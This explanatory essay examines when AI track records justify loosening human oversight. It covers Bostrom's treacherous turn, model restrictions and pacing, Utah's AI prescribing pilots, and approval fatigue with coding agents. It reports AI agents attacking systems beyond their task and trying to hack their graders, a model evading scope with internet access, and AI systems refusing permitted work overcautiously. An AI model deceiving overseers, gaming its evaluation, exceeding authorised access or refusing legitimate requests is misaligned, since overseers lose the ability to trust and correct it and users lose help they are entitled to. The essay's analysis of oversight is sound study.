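Counting past errors is useful if future errors will resemble them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this assumption could fail badly for AI. In his scenario, early AI systems cause some accidents, later ones cause fewer, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. They then trust a very capable system because it behaved well in a restricted setting. But a system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still shut it down. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when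 such a system becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

An AI can become dangerous as it grows more capable without ever having pretended to be safe. Bostrom imagines an AI that aims to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to be helpful. Once it is strong enough, it may find that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier behaviour was sincere.

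One reply is that evidence about conduct accumulates too, but this helps only if a deceptive system would misbehave in tests fairly often. If it would misbehave in one test in 100, its chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a well-intentioned system would always pass, 300 clean results then multiply the odds in favour of good intentions by about 20. But a deceptive system that would misbehave only once in 100,000 tests has a 99.7% chance of passing all 300, so clean results would barely change the odds. A system may also become more skilful at deception as it improves, which would make clean results weaker evidence.

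Real incidents give the reply some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the software grading them. The incident, named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did little economic damage. The agents acted before they were powerful enough to succeed, so people got a warning, but incidents of this kind can't reveal systems that wait.

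Amodei also thinks the value of a record depends on how much the systems differ. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, which is close to Bostrom's point. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which assumes that the next models will not differ from today's in the ways that matter.

Both arguments allow a practical rule that a model's record is evidence only about options it actually had. A coding agent without access to the live database can't delete it, so the fact that it hasn't is not evidence about its judgement. If the company grants access and the agent then works safely through thousands of tasks, its record begins to count as evidence of good judgement. When a model gains a new permission or a new ability, its old record doesn't cover it, so control should be tight at first, even if the model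 has behaved perfectly until then.

### Restrictions prompted by ability

OpenAI followed this reasoning with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had published a replica.

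The lack of visible harm before November is weak evidence, since the restriction itself might have prevented harm. The years afterwards are better evidence, because anyone could download the full model and it caused no visible wave of disinformation. In 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its much stronger models without gaining a meaningfully larger audience. The fear about GPT-2 was almost certainly exaggerated, but the delay did little harm and gave researchers some time to study misuse and detection.

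In 2026 companies restricted models over abilities that were much easier to demonstrate. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The organisations were to find and repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI judged that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, according to *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026). Astra could independently find flaws in real software and chain them into an attack. OpenAI limited the most advanced capability to partners it chose.

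A company can also release a model but block certain topics. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 publicly, but it offered a public model called Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in one broad test, mostly science questions, to an older, weaker model. Another tester reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. Such a block denies some legitimate users the help they need, but everyone else gets most of the benefit of the stronger model.

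### Restrictions prompted by conduct

Other restrictions in 2026 were responses to how models behaved. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

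OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some training in August.

The reason for a restriction determines when the company can lift it. To lift its restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would need good evidence that the model's behaviour had improved. Better behaviour would not solve the problem with Mythos Preview, because a perfectly obedient model is just as useful to a hacker who gets it to cooperate. Anthropic would need better safeguards against misuse, or the owners of the vulnerable software would need time to fix it. Anthropic's restriction would also protect less if a rival released an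 equally capable model without restrictions. But a rival's release of a deceptive model would not be a reason for OpenAI to release one too.

Sometimes both reasons apply. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did little damage because they were limited in ability, not because they behaved well. If a company makes such agents more capable without correcting their behaviour, the next incident will be worse, even if it is no more likely.

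### The case for pacing development

Amodei bases his case for slower development on that combination. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models help to build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast, but his argument requires only the weaker claim that abilities are growing faster than developers are learning to control behaviour.

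He does not propose to stop training. Instead, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support.
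3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify it.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study alignment. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, as well as a speed limit on AI that improves AI. It rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic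 is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations separate today's AI from an AI that nobody can stop, so the waits would total 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

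On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year that Amodei says would help. So Häggström's calculation counts heavily against the voluntary wait but much less against the legal one. Both totals are generous estimates of the delay, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that when Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, it also pushes them to build more powerful AI sooner.

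#### What slowing down costs

Other critics object that any slowdown costs too much. In an interview quoted in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei suggests accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as insurance against the risks. After ten years, the slower economy would be about 9% smaller, and it would need about one more year to reach the size the faster one had by then. That seems a small loss if the danger is real, but the figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

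An average also doesn't show who would be harmed by a delay. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay. His argument depends on the delay preventing a larger loss, so waiting without doing useful safety work would be very hard to justify.

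#### Who decides and who gets access

Restrictions also concentrate power. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour of pacing, and The AI Daily Brief reports that critics accused them of seeking rules that would protect their employers. Compulsory testing can protect large companies even if nobody intends it, because they can absorb the cost more easily than small publishers of open models, a problem raised in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

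When a company restricts a release, it decides who may use the best tools for finding software flaws, and the organisations it leaves out have to defend themselves with weaker ones. Outsiders also cannot check the company's claims. For example, nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5.

Amodei's proposals would address part of this problem. He wants legal requirements, a public agency with the power to lengthen the waiting period, and federal rules that leave states free to go further in most areas. Embedded evaluators would see more than the public does. But they can reassure others only if they are allowed to publish what they find, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in October.

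#### Thresholds set on weak evidence

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AIs "above a specified capability level". A pacing policy therefore needs a way to measure capability, and it has all the difficulties of setting a threshold. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a supporter of pacing who admits to having no idea how to measure the limit. Pretraining loss is one candidate, but it has the weaknesses already described. Benchmark scores can also mislead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

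The greater the burden a restriction imposes, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. In the earlier calculation, the safeguards imposed a burden of 20 units and were worthwhile if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 2%. If the burden were 450 units, the chance would have to exceed 50%. A 14-day wait or a staged release imposes a small enough burden to justify on reasonable suspicion, and GPT-2 shows that such a precaution can do little harm even if the suspicion is wrong. A ban lasting years would need far better evidence about where the thresholds lie than anyone has yet produced.

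## When better output justifies looser control

Even a light restriction has a cost every day that it stays in place. A doctor who approves each of an AI's prescriptions has less time for other patients, and a programmer who approves each command an agent wants to run has to keep stopping work. If a model's output improves, the people in charge can reasonably drop some of these checks, provided that:

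- the harm they fear comes mainly from the model's errors;
- each error does limited damage that someone can undo;
- the model earned its good record in the same use;
- they can restore the control if they need it.

A lower error rate is evidence only about errors, so it can't justify loosening a control that guards against misuse or deliberate bad behaviour.

The limit on damage matters because a good record shows how often errors occur but not how bad the next one could be. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of uses and a typical error costs $20, for an average of 20 cents per use. If one error in a thousand costs $1 million instead, the average rises by about $10 per use, but a trial of 500 uses has only a 0.5% chance of including such an error.

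The right time for a check also depends on whether someone can undo the error. A physician who finds the next day that a patient has the wrong skin cream can still tell the patient to stop using it. But a check on an agent that might delete the only copy of a database has to come before the deletion, because no one can restore the data afterward.

A success rate is an average over the cases a model has handled. A customer-service agent with thousands of good replies about late deliveries may have handled only a few fraud disputes. Its record then supports looser control of its replies about deliveries, but not about fraud.

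Restoring control takes practiced reviewers and good records as well as authority. A company that has dismissed its reviewers, or left them without practice for a year, can't quickly bring back careful review. It also can't correct past errors unless it kept a record of what the model did.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A trial in Utah meets these conditions better than most. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a company based in New York, began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system proposes a treatment within about 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from preapproved treatments that go on the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Oversight loosens in stages:

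| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports Nolla's own description, in which two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and the monthly sample in the third stage is 10%. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

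Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. By the 3/n shortcut, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.6%, which would allow 600 errors in 100,000 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using one, but it would not be for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

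However, the pilot does not require physicians to agree with every prescription. They could object to five of the first 100 and still meet the 95% agreement requirement, which would put the upper limit on the rate of objections at about 10%. Only serious adverse events must be zero, and for those an upper limit of 0.6% is not very reassuring, because it would allow 600 serious injuries among 100,000 acne patients, which would be a scandal. We can expect far fewer mainly because doctors already know the treatments, which Nolla describes as low-risk and backed by decades of evidence. The trial can show whether the AI chooses among the creams roughly as physicians would, but it cannot establish that the creams are safe.

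#### What 500 patients cannot show

If a severe harm affects one patient in 5,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 500 patients will experience it, but about 20 in 100,000 would. Harms that develop slowly may also go unnoticed, since the first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks.

The patients may change too, as Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to extend the programme to patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Results from adults with acne are weak evidence about teenagers with acne and almost no evidence about whether the AI can recognise either infection.

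Changing the model causes the same difficulty. In an older Utah pilot run by another company, Doctronic, an AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be overly cautious, and Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the physicians would have reviewed a version no longer in use. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan. The state could use that rule to send Nolla back to the first stage after a major update.

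#### What agreement with physicians measures

Doctronic's first results also show how hard an agreement rate is to interpret. When the AI recommended a renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed the other 9% of cases and agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of them, which raised the share with at least one physician in favour to 97%. If physicians differ this often, many of the AI's apparent errors may be matters of opinion. But no second physician reviewed the 91% that the first had approved, so this procedure could only raise the agreement rate.

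Utah has since made Doctronic's test stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company could once advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 error-free prescriptions in a group would have put an upper limit of 11% on that group's error rate. With 250, the limit is 1.2%.

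The state also sets stricter requirements where errors would do more harm. Legion Health's refill system must refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality or mania. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that the system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before physicians switch to random checks. No prescribing pilot so far covers controlled substances.

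Doctors' organisations have objected to the refill pilot. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that making clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk, because medicine also takes "judgment, context, and accountability". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement with Doctronic only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. State officials have since set up a working group with the board.

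Whyte's objection applies most clearly to Nolla's third stage. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, so an injured patient has someone to hold responsible. But if physicians check a 10% sample, nobody reads the other 90% unless the system refers a case to a person or a patient reports a side effect. If one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 prescriptions include about ten wrong ones, and there is a 35% chance that the sample contains none. Sampling can reveal a large rise in errors, but it protects few patients.

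### How programmers loosen control

In Utah the state has to approve each step, but programmers who use coding agents can usually decide for themselves how closely to supervise them. Anthropic studied how programmers supervise its own agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with about 5% for new users.

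Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced approval with monitoring. But a higher interruption rate does not show that users interrupt at the right moments, and people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also acknowledges that the product required approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted a different setting from the start and only needed time to find it.

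Anthropic concludes from this study and from capability tests that people give models less freedom than the models "can handle". That conclusion needs care, because handling a long task shows capability, but people have to base a model's freedom on how reliable it is and how much damage it could do.

### Checks that catch very little

Users may also loosen control because approving things is tedious. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, although they have to take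 over in the situations that demand the most skill.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and gave them AI advice of varying quality or none. Recruiters with better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to follow its recommendations automatically.

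A much larger recent experiment found the same inattention among people approving an agent's actions. Anthropic ran it before changing Claude Code's default in August 2026 from manual approval to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment, where each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

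The people caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Together, the people and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in longer sessions without interruptions. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue".

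Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, they may have given the agent different work in each mode, and another model graded the harm.

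#### When people and AI do worse together

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and came mostly from tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain.

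People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance, presumably because people often overruled good advice or could not tell it from bad. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have since overtaken people at many more tasks. A human check that improved results in 2022 could therefore be making them worse now, but only testing the particular task would show whether it is.

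#### Removing the check or redesigning it

Removing a human check leaves in place the dangerous commands it was meant to catch, though these findings are sometimes used to argue for removing such checks. If a check catches almost nothing, dropping it does lose almost nothing, and keeping it can do harm when managers count on it and omit other protections. But Anthropic could stop asking users for approval because it had a substitute that caught more, and it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

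The same people also seem to check more carefully when they have something worth checking. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they show that users are at least reading the plans. A programmer who reviews one plan carefully and leaves routine commands to the classifier probably has more control than one who clicks "approve" a hundred times.

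A company can test its own check by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If reviewers catch 10% of them, the company should redesign or replace the check. If they catch 80%, better output alone doesn't justify dropping the check, and the company has to compare the cost of the reviewers' time with the cost of the errors they stop.

The meta-analysis compares performance, so it also leaves out some reasons for keeping a person involved. For example, a patient may want a named person to answer for a decision even if that person does not make it more accurate.

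### Putting attention where the model is weakest

If reviewers can check only part of a model's work, their choice of which part to check matters. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out whole social-science projects, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In half of the 200 main runs, the model completed every stage without human involvement and wrote its own code for the data. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Three experts who did not know which runs were supervised found critical failures, such as invented references, in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

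The four datasets differed in how familiar they were likely to be to the model. As a rough guide, Zhu and colleagues counted how many results each name returned in PubMed, a database of medical research:

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, unsupervised | Failures, with gates and fixed code | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 |
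| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty China | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 |

The supervised design helped most on the Qing-dynasty registers, where the model did worst alone. But the other three datasets show no steady trend, so the evidence that supervision helps more where the model does worse alone comes largely from one dataset.

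The comparison also changes the human approvals and the fixed code at the same time. In a smaller experiment that separated them, the full design failed in 4 of 20 runs. Removing only the human approvals raised this to 7, which could easily be chance. Removing only the fixed code raised it to 9, and removing both raised it to 14. Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment only on the two Chinese health surveys, so they cannot show that human approval in particular was most useful on the unfamiliar registers. They also counted a run as a failure only if defective work went forward, so a person could lower the failure rate by rejecting bad projects, which is useful but does not make the research better.

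Zhu and colleagues also derive how much of a researcher's oversight should go to a human gate at one stage of the work, with the rest going to general supervision. In their model the best share is

(1/A) × log(χnA / Z),

where A and Z measure how much attention achieves at the gate and in general supervision, n is the number of candidate outputs, and χ is higher when those outputs are more alike. If χ is 1 and A and Z are both 2, the share is 80% for five candidates and zero for one, so sometimes the best choice is no gate at all. The model's familiarity with the material doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how much the whole design helps, but not how to divide attention within a single task.

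A company can catch more errors with the same amount of review by moving reviewers' attention to the tasks where its model is weakest. Suppose the model produces 900 familiar reports with an error rate of 1% and 100 unfamiliar ones with an error rate of 20%, for a total of 29 errors. A reviewer who has time for 100 reports and catches every error in them will find about three errors by picking reports at random, or 20 by reading the unfamiliar ones. The company can then loosen control over the familiar work without spending more on review. It should still read a few familiar reports at random, because it may be wrong about where the model is weak.

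### Whether AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a general case for this kind of gradual loosening in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, because people and institutions take time to adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Other industries, they point out, use many methods that fall between having a person approve everything and having no control at all, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They expect more human work to consist of controlling machines as machines take over more tasks.

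Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, in which new models over two years became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. On that evidence, a company that loosens control as accuracy improves will loosen it too soon. Anthropic observed that users let models do less than the models can, and this may therefore be sensible caution.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that people are already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. They also argue that systems that can do research and make their own plans will not stay within the limits that held back earlier technologies. The dispute is therefore partly about how much time there will be to learn from mistakes.

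Events in 2026 partly support each side. Nolla's AI may choose only among acne treatments, under a one-year contract that the state can end at any time for any reason. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect limits much like these in medicine. Alexander's view better fits what happened in software, where automatic approval went from an option to the default for many Claude Code users without any regulator's involvement. His view also better fits METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, partly because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research does not mean faster adoption in hospitals or banks.

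A company deciding on a single check doesn't have to settle whether AI as a whole is a normal technology. AI that prescribes acne treatment can be one even if AI as a whole is not, because its errors are the main danger and a physician can correct most of them. An agent that can reach the open internet is a harder case. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems unrelated to their task, and a record of accurate work would not have ruled out such attacks.

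### When to tighten again

A company that loosens a control should decide at the same time what would make it restore that control. The clearest reason is a switch to a new model, because the existing record covers only the old one. Instead of repeating the whole trial, the company can run the new model on past cases and have people review the answers that differ from the old model's. If 300 answers out of 10,000 differ, reviewers can read all 300 in a reasonable time. They should also read some of the unchanged answers, since both models may be wrong.

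A model that is given new tools needs tighter control, even if the model itself stays the same. A coding agent that moves from a test copy of a database to the live one may make mistakes at the same rate as before, but some of them will now be permanent. The company can require approval for any action that changes the database and let the agent read from it freely.

A new use needs its own track record, which is why Utah made Doctronic qualify separately for each group of medicines. A use can also change gradually without anyone deciding to change it, which can be hard to notice. For example, an acne app might begin to attract older patients, or patients who have already tried several treatments. Comparing each month's patients with those in the original trial would reveal the change.

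After an incident, tightening only part of the control may be enough. Utah removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's drug list while the pilot continued. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

One serious injury should be enough to stop a programme like Nolla's until someone has found the cause. For minor errors, the company can decide in advance how many will trigger a return to full review. Suppose physicians check 50 prescriptions a week, the company accepts an error rate of 0.6%, and full review resumes after two errors in one week. At the accepted error rate, the company will have to tolerate about two false alarms a year. If the true rate rises to 5%, each week has a 72% chance of triggering full review, so the company will probably discover the decline within two weeks.
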